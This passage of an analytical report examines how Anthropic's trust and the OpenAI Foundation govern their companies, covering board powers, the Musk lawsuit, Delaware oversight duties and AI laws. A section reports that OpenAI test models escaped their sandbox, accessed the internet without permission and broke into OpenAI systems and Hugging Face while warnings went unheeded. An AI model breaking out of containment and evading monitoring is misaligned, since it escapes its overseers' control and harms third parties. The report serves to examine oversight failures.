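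Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar, discussed the filing with Kevin Frazier in November on a Lawfare podcast, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Some of that pressure does not depend on shareholder votes. Anthropic pays many of its staff partly in shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to keep them and to raise more money. The trust can protect directors from dismissal by angry investors, but it cannot prevent those effects.

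### Secrecy, selection and expertise

For three years, outsiders could not see the trust's rules. Four days before the registration statement appeared, the Wall Street Journal complained that they were still undisclosed, in an article that a Swiss magazine published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The article also said the trust could block important decisions. loops reads the certificate more narrowly, as requiring Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust could then try to stop them through its directors, but this might not have worked because it had only three of the six.

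A second private document may matter as much as the trust agreement. The certificate implied that the trust had signed a voting agreement with other shareholders, and loops points out that this could require the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. Such agreements do this at venture-backed companies. The trust is much less obscure now that the prospectus has disclosed the trustees' terms, how they choose their successors and the extra approval for one seat.

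Critics have also questioned whether trustees whom the company chose can be independent of it. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Four of the original five have left, which weakens the founders' direct link to the trust. But the first trustees chose their successors, so trustees may keep choosing people with a similar outlook even without pressure from the founders.

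Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the trust to the company is more concerning. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. Still, the rule against owning shares is meant to stop trustees from gaining by pleasing the company, and a senior job there can also be worth a great deal. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce the temptation.

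Another complaint is that the trust is too far removed from important decisions. Popular AI notes that the registration statement gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the company and choose directors, who supervise the executives who decide how to train and release Claude. In this respect the trust resembles any shareholder with the power to elect a board, as Anthropic intended. In its 2023 announcement, the company called the trust "a different kind of stockholder" and said it expected the board to make the important decisions.

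The trust's distance from management has advantages, since part-time trustees would make poor managers, and a trust that intervened in each release would need technical staff. But it also makes the trust slow to act. If the trustees thought a release was dangerous and their directors disagreed, they would have to find new directors, elect them and wait for them to act. A model can be in use around the world before that process has properly begun.

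Electing the right directors in advance therefore matters more than any later intervention, and the trust's record on this disappoints some of those who care most about AI risk. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees in office at the listing had made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic lists that field first among the kinds of expertise it wants from them. Christiano, the only AI safety specialist among the original five, left in 2024 and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Two directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, sit on the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan comes from medicine, and Liddell from finance and government. Narasimhan's years in an industry where regulators can keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it is safe are useful experience for the job. But neither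 he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so on technical questions they will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff choose to tell them.

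## OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints the whole board

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Anthropic's trust, by comparison, elects four of the company's seven directors and shares power with the founders. The Foundation has nearly complete control on paper, but since the appointments of 2026, nine of its eleven known directors have also sat on the Group's board, so most of them are supervising their own work.

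### The nonprofit of 2015

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shares or owners. It aimed to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that the directors were also the nonprofit's only members, so they alone could elect and remove one another.

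OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 let a simple majority of directors appoint and remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. There were no shareholders who could vote the directors out. The earliest tax filings list three directors: Altman, Musk and Chris Clark, an OpenAI employee. Brockman and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity Open Philanthropy, had joined by 2017. In November 2023, four of the six directors voted to remove Altman and Brockman from the board.

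### The capped-profit company of 2019

Donations could not pay for the computing OpenAI wanted. In 2019 the board moved the business and its staff into a for-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC, which could take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal commentary site, investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any profit above that limit went to the nonprofit. The cap would matter only if OpenAI made enormous profits, as it might if it built AGI.

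The nonprofit's directors controlled the new company, and Fried and Reiter conclude that these directors apparently had no obligation except to carry out the mission. Investors knew this when they invested. OpenAI told them it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation." Microsoft came to own 49% of the company but could not vote for any director. The nonprofit controlled the company with a stake of about 2%, according to a 2023 press figure that appears in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee.

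Until 2025, OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the directors could have decided never to sell it.

### The recapitalisation of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no special powers and would have spent its money on health care, education and science. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

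OpenAI was soon considering stronger rights for the nonprofit, though for a different reason. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, reported that the company might give the nonprofit special votes to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. The company completed the recapitalisation on 28 October.

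| | 2019 company | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | An ordinary minority vote | Appoints every director and can halt model releases |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9% to 19% | 26% at closing, plus a warrant |
| If profit and mission conflict | The mission comes first | Directors balance the two | The mission alone on safety and security, a balance on everything else |

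The nonprofit ended up with a much larger share of the equity and less authority over the business. It also gave up its claim to profits above the caps. Whether that was a good trade depends partly on the warrant, which entitles the Foundation to an undisclosed number of additional shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when caution might serve the public better, which could bias its decisions about releasing models.

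### Why the Foundation's stake and its board power move separately

When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Funding rounds dilute the Foundation like any other shareholder. If the Group issued new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged total and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake would fall to 23.4%.

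OpenAI's page still gives only the Foundation's stake at closing, so the percentage after the 2026 rounds must be estimated. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake's value at close to $200 billion in September, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported a value of $852 billion for the whole company in May. If both figures are based on the same valuation, the Foundation had about 23%.

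This dilution does not affect who chooses the board. The Foundation controls the seats through OpenAI's Class N common stock, which only it holds. (Anthropic's stock of the same name has almost no votes.) Fried and Reiter read the Group's certificate of incorporation as giving the Foundation a majority of the votes for directors as long as it owns a single Class N share, so it could sell all its other stock and still pick the entire board. It could also surrender the Class N stock and remain wealthy through its other shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with OpenAI, leaves that choice to the Foundation's own board.

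The Class N stock also comes with vetoes. Without the Foundation's written approval, the Group cannot:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that votes for directors, apart from some Class B stock, mainly for acquisitions
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm, even through a merger

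The reference to mergers closes the gap that Delaware's default merger rules leave in a class's protection.

### Removing a director or the chief executive

The Foundation's board can remove a Group director by its own vote, without a shareholders' meeting. Other shareholders can also remove directors if holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation agree, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three people on a board of nine. The Foundation appoints the replacements, so the other shareholders cannot install their own candidates.

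Microsoft could probably have blocked any such removal at first. At closing it owned 27 of every 74 shares that did not belong to the Foundation, or about 36%. If each share carried one vote, the other holders had 64%, just short of the two-thirds needed. But if later rounds cut the Foundation's stake to 23% and Microsoft's in proportion, Microsoft now has about 31% of those votes, and the others could reach two-thirds without it.

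The chief executive is better protected. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in 2026, examined the bylaws the Group adopted during the recapitalisation. He found that firing the chief executive takes two-thirds of the Group's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The Group appears to have eight nonemployee directors, so firing Altman would take six votes and three directors could block it.

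The Foundation may be able to get round that rule. Suppose four of the eight wanted to dismiss Altman, and the two people who sit only on the Foundation's board agreed. The four would be two votes short at the Group, but the six would be a majority of the Foundation's eleven directors. Unless the Foundation's bylaws require more than a majority, the six could replace the Group directors who disagreed, and the Group's board could vote again. They would need to be determined, because they would still sit on the Foundation's board with the colleagues they had removed from the Group's.

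### What the attorneys general required

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). She began reviewing the recapitalization in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse its terms. She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in that state. Both agreed not to object to the deal in return for about 20 commitments, but neither formally endorsed it.

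The most important commitment is that the Group's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. This replaces their usual duty to balance competing interests, and the certificate protects them from liability for following it. If staff found that a lucrative new model could help amateurs break into hospital networks, a director could not count the expected revenue as a reason to release it.

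A director could still vote for the release in the sincere belief that it serves the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They might think that the model would help defenders more than attackers, or that OpenAI needs to stay ahead of less careful rivals. The rule excludes shareholders' profits as a reason, but directors can often find a mission-based argument for the profitable choice. The rule also doesn't clearly cover lobbying, a gap that Not For Private Gain criticizes because commercial interests and the mission can conflict there too.

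The Safety and Security Committee can act without waiting for the Group's directors. It reviews how the whole enterprise develops and deploys models, and it can halt a release or require lesser safety measures. The California memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays.

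Outsiders cannot tell exactly how far that approval right extends, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The right clearly covers a decision to release a model, but it might not cover a military contract or a change in how the company monitors its own systems. The Foundation's full board could also reduce the committee's authority after notifying the attorney general. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff.

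Some other conditions are meant to keep the Foundation informed and separate from the Group. The committee's chair may not be a Group director but can attend all the Group's board meetings and receives the same papers. A second Foundation director also had to be off the Group's board within a year of the recapitalisation. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, although the Group's board decides who qualifies. The Group must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission, which Delaware law does not require.

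The Group also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from OpenAI's earlier years. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain doubts that it legally binds the company.

The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments, and they could probably also intervene if the Foundation kept directors who were undermining the mission. Their agreements require regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, which give two states unusual insight into an AI developer. But the discussions are private, and a state legal office would find it hard to judge whether a particular model was safe.

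### Two boards with nearly the same people

The main objection to this structure is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said that the two boards were virtually identical and that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

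OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance." A separate Foundation board would learn about the business second-hand and might hear of a problem too late to act. Directors who attend the Group's meetings know what its executives are planning. But Kolter has shown that an observer can get much of that information, so the Foundation did not need to put nearly everyone on both boards to stay informed.

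The overlap matters less for safety decisions than critics sometimes suggest, because directors must put the mission first on both boards. It is more troubling where their duties differ. For example, if the Group wanted to buy another company with stock that diluted the Foundation's stake, the Group's directors would have to balance several interests, while the Foundation's directors would owe their loyalty to the charity. Because the same nine people would decide for both sides, no one would be negotiating for the Foundation. The attorneys general require these directors to take annual training on their separate duties, but the Group's own compliance officer helps provide it.

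Not For Private Gain also warns that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the Group, the Foundation's power to appoint the Group's board would chiefly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The public, however, understands the structure as a way to protect humanity from investors. OpenAI reportedly had a similar defensive purpose in mind when it considered using special voting rights to guard against Musk.

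Fried and Reiter worry about almost the opposite problem, that directors whom investors cannot replace may do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and protected the company's social mission. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several American states sold its securities. Unilever then gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel. The directors' decision therefore hurt investors and led to the reverse of what the directors wanted.

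Fried and Reiter count the 2023 attempt to remove Altman as a second such failure, and argue that the new structure leaves OpenAI open to another. Two companies are a small sample, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss. Still, their argument suggests that the overlap may be useful, because directors who also answer for the Group's finances are less likely to wreck it over a point of principle. The same responsibility could make them slow to stop a profitable mistake, which is the failure the attorneys general were trying to prevent.

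### The directors appointed in 2026

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American financial company BNY, would join both boards. Neither appointment reduced the overlap between the boards. Not For Private Gain also pointed out that both men's companies are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. A customer has a weaker tie to OpenAI than a shareholder does, but a bank that relies on OpenAI's models has some reason to want better ones sooner.

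By September, Kolter was still the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the Group's board, and Not For Private Gain complained about this in its review that month. The Foundation had until late October to add a second such director, and later in September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer at the Group.

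Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI consistent with human interests. He remained a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The Foundation said he would recuse himself there from anything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

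His appointment satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who are not on the Group's board. California's condition is that at least one "current" Foundation director, in addition to the committee's chair, will serve only on the Foundation's board. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. If so, adding a newcomer does not strictly comply, though it serves the same purpose and brings in more relevant expertise than moving a sitting director would have. Kolter and Christiano still have only two of the eleven votes, so they can raise concerns but need four other directors to win a vote of the full board.

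### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk asked a court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused the two men of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning OpenAI into a business. According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay up to $150 billion to the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given the money without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce.

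The outcome of the trial in Oakland, California, depended on whether Musk had sued within the three-year deadline. OpenAI argued that he had not, because his direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk argued, according to the Daily Journal, that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on profit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial, because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

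On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reports. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival company.

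Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and she thought the evidence supported the jury's finding.

The verdict did not change the Foundation's control. It did not establish that the recapitalisation was lawful or that the Foundation's powers are strong enough to protect the mission. Nor did it settle whether the attorneys general could bring their own case, and California expressly reserved its rights when it signed the memorandum.

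### Whether the Foundation's control would survive a flotation

OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing usually ends the special rights of preferred stock, but OpenAI's Class N stock is common stock. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation keeps its powers for as long as it holds that stock, and none of the conditions published by the attorneys general ends those powers at a listing.

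The Foundation could agree to weaken its Class N rights. Underwriters might argue that investors would pay more for shares that let them vote for directors, and the Group would need the Foundation's written approval to create those shares. Most of the people deciding whether to approve would also be directors of the Group, which would be trying to raise the money. The Foundation would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to any material cut in those rights. The attorney general has no automatic veto but would have enough time to prepare a lawsuit.

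The committee's power to halt releases is harder to assess because its approval right depends on the unpublished contract between the Foundation and the Group. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right and the Class N powers will continue after a listing. A prospectus would probably have to describe them, as Anthropic's prospectus described the powers of its trust.

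## How a board presses a chief executive

Directors who do not want to dismiss a chief executive can constrain them in several other ways. The mildest is to ask a question, and another is to use the power to halt a model's release. All of these methods depend on how much the directors know.

### Steps short of dismissal

The table lists seven steps, from the gentlest to the most forceful.

| Step | What the board needs to know | How a chief executive can blunt it |
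| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and requests for documents | Which records exist and which events matter | Answer narrowly, or bury the important page in a long file |
| Meetings without the chief executive | Which employees to invite | Coach them beforehand, or find out afterwards who complained |
| Outside investigation | Which events, dates and records it should cover | Help choose the investigators and narrow their task |
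| Conditions on budget or pay | What safety work costs and how to measure it | Meet the target without serving its purpose |
| Required approval | Which decisions are coming, and when | Argue that the rule does not apply, or ask at the last minute |
| Delay of a release | What is wrong with the model and what would fix it | Promise customers a date, or keep using the model internally |
| Threat of removal | How many directors would vote for it, and who would take over | Rally staff and investors, or threaten to leave first |

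A precise question is harder to evade than a general one. A director who asks whether the company tests its models safely will almost certainly be told yes. If the director instead asks for a list of every test in the past three months in which a model reached the internet without permission, and for the name of the person who let each test continue, staff must either produce the list or admit that they do not keep one.

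Directors can meet without the chief executive to hear privately from the head of safety or the company's lawyers. Nasdaq requires independent directors to meet regularly without the chief executive, so Anthropic's must do so. But employees who speak frankly still depend on the chief executive for promotion, and a director loyal to the chief executive can reveal who said what.

Outside investigators can compare what executives told the board with the company's emails and logs. The board should hire them itself, because a chief executive who hires them can decide what they look at. They should report to directors who took no part in the events.

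Pay gives directors little leverage over a founder who is already rich. Dario Amodei's Anthropic shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a $20 million bonus for meeting safety targets would add only 0.1% to that. Conditions on the budget give directors more leverage, because even a rich founder needs the company's money to train a model. A board could refuse to fund a larger training run until staff can monitor the current one.

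An approval rule works only if executives admit that it applies. In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, said a board could not accept such conduct, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. Schizer was assuming that the allegation was true, and the jury never ruled on it. As a safeguard, Sharma (2026) recommends in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that anyone who overrides a safety rule be required to put their name and reasons on record before the release.

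Directors who want to delay a release also need to know whether the company can afford it. Sharma suggests they ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch. Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026 come to about $17 billion per 90 days if the payments are evenly spread. The money from its share sales would therefore last through such a delay even if the company earned nothing.

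Schizer testified that dismissal is appropriate if a board concludes that the chief executive is not advancing the organisation's mission. But a threat of dismissal has little effect on a chief executive who knows the board lacks the votes to carry it out. At OpenAI Group, three of the eight nonemployee directors can apparently block a dismissal, and at SpaceX the directors cannot dismiss Musk.

### The delays that OpenAI's committee requested

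Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, gave rare public evidence of directors slowing down a frontier developer. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models." He said it had also asked many times for information or more data before its final review, and that some of those requests had delayed a model too. Kolter said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority, according to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript.

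A board's request for information can have much of the force of a veto if the company must answer it before releasing a model. An executive who wants to launch quickly then has a reason to reply quickly. The request would have little effect if the company could release the model first and send the data later.

The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that the delays caused them little trouble. The committee also relies on executives for much of its information. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company's leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee has to know what to ask them, though it can hold a model back until they answer.

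### Who decides on releases at OpenAI and Anthropic

Executives make the initial decision at both companies. At OpenAI, the committee then oversees it under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. Sharma describes Anthropic's process from its prospectus and its equivalent policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who assesses the model | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, including a Frontier Red Team that studies its use in cyberattacks |
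| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated alternate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| When directors have a defined role | The committee reviews major releases | The board and the trust must approve if the case rests heavily on the risks from other AI systems |
| Who can overrule the executives | The Safety and Security Committee | The board, under its general legal authority |
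| What directors may weigh on safety | The mission alone | Profit, the people affected and the public benefit |

OpenAI's committee has the stronger explicit power. No published rule requires Anthropic's executives to bring each release to their board.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve a risk report if executives rely heavily on the claim that a model adds little danger because rivals will release something similar. A company in a race can nearly always make that claim. The rule gives the trustees a direct vote, whereas they can usually act only through the directors they elect.

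The rule depends on someone deciding that the executives have relied "heavily" on the claim, and the executives could avoid a vote by basing their argument on something else. Sharma asks who makes sure that Anthropic gets the required approvals before it goes ahead. Outside shareholders would find it hard to challenge trustees who approved a report carelessly, because shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit.

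### The duty of oversight

Delaware law requires directors to make some effort to find out what is going wrong. The duty takes its name from *Caremark* (1996), a Court of Chancery case about a health care company that had paid roughly $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Under the test that Delaware's Supreme Court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore it or its warnings. The court treats a breach as disloyalty, so the certificate of incorporation cannot free directors from paying damages. But shareholders have to show bad faith, and few succeed.

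*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made directors' duty of oversight more demanding for a company's central risk. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated warnings, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to pass such warnings on. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not show that the directors themselves had made any effort to monitor food safety. Because the company sold only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and the directors needed their own system for monitoring it.

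The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, relied on whatever management chose to report, and accepted management's assurances after the first crash that the aircraft was safe. The court let the case proceed, and the defendants settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Neither the Blue Bell nor the Boeing ruling followed a trial, so they establish only what shareholders must allege for such a case to proceed.

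A court would probably treat dangerous model behaviour as a central risk at a frontier AI developer. The developer's directors would then need a committee or something similar to monitor that risk, regular discussion of it, and a way for serious warnings to reach them. They would not have to choose particular safeguards or avoid a risky project. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that executives also owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warnings upwards.

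The duty is weaker when a company has taken a bad risk without breaking the law. Hackers had used software made by SolarWinds to reach thousands of its customers, and shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The same court dismissed the claim in 2022. It thought the oversight was poor but found no bad faith, and it noted that the directors had not let the company break any law. AI safety laws therefore matter to directors even when the fines are small, because such laws make it easier to argue that a board ignored its legal duties.

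### What California and the European Union ask of boards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law does not require the board to approve the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size.

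SB 53's most useful provision for directors requires a large developer to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses a particular officer or director, the company need not share it with that person. Directors therefore get information that the chief executive has not selected for them. But quarterly updates may come too late, and employees have to trust the channel enough to use it.

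OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assign oversight of severe risks, for example to a board committee, and to name the executives who manage those risks. They also agree to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to check that the process works, and to give all these people enough staff, money and information.

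OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. Under it, the company assesses models it has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get round human oversight. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it omits a promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. Breaking the newer framework can lead to penalties under SB 53, so the stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework may have less legal force.

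Europe's rules also have a gap for models that a company uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the model chiefly responsible for OpenAI's most serious known safety incident.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No one had told them to do this. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

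Staff had several chances to stop the tests. The date of the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the other dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw a model communicating without permission and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance |
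| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The models' activity crashed an internal service | Staff repaired the service, and testing resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July |

OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee heard about any of the earlier warnings. If the leaders handling the outage did not understand the problem, Altman may not have known about it either, and asking him might have produced an honest but useless answer. A director could have learned more by asking which tests ran without monitoring, which required no knowledge of the models' behaviour. OpenAI had systems that monitored models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that the current version of those systems would have alerted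 the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The committee's best-known power was also of little use here, because nobody planned to release the prototype. Its remit covers the whole organisation, but a committee that receives most of its briefings before launches can easily miss a danger that arises in testing.

There is little public evidence of what the committee did afterwards. On 24 July, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee," according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes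 these measures as costly and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Six days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had judged to have a critical level of hacking ability. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but that its reasoning was harder to monitor. A careful committee would have had many questions about that combination. OpenAI does not mention the committee in any of these three posts or in its main account of the incident. The committee may have demanded the pause, approved it or only heard about it.

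It also had no up-to-date standard for judging Astra. OpenAI had promised to revise the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the critical level, and in August it announced that it would update the framework. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not yet done so, and that the framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to independently investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the decision to let the test continue, which directors would most need to understand to judge management. OpenAI described both in its own report.

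The directors would probably have a good defence to a claim under Delaware's duty of oversight. OpenAI had a safety committee, although it belongs to the Foundation's board and no court has decided whether OpenAI Group's directors can rely on it. If the warnings never reached the directors, shareholders would struggle to show that the directors had knowingly ignored any. The defence would be weaker after a second, similar incident, because the directors now know about the first.

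### What OpenAI has disclosed since September

On 9 September, as he joined the committee, Paul Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by then, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch.

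A week later OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting incidents internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It had already promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. In its August account of these rules, OpenAI did not explain when staff must tell the committee.

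OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to write a structured safety document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the committee had to approve those documents, it could intervene during training instead of waiting for a release. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

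Korbak, Wang and Balesni also wrote to the committee in early October, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a week after OpenAI had dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and asked for clear rules on working with outside experts. They denied leaking to the press or exceeding the mandates of their jobs, though the letter gives only their side. If they are right that former colleagues are afraid, directors will learn less from employees.

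### Board staff and internal audit

Part-time directors cannot read test logs or follow every alert, so one remedy is to give them their own staff, which OpenAI's committee apparently lacks. Not For Private Gain reports that Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, testified in answer to a question about safety research that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." But the Foundation's most important job is to supervise the company.

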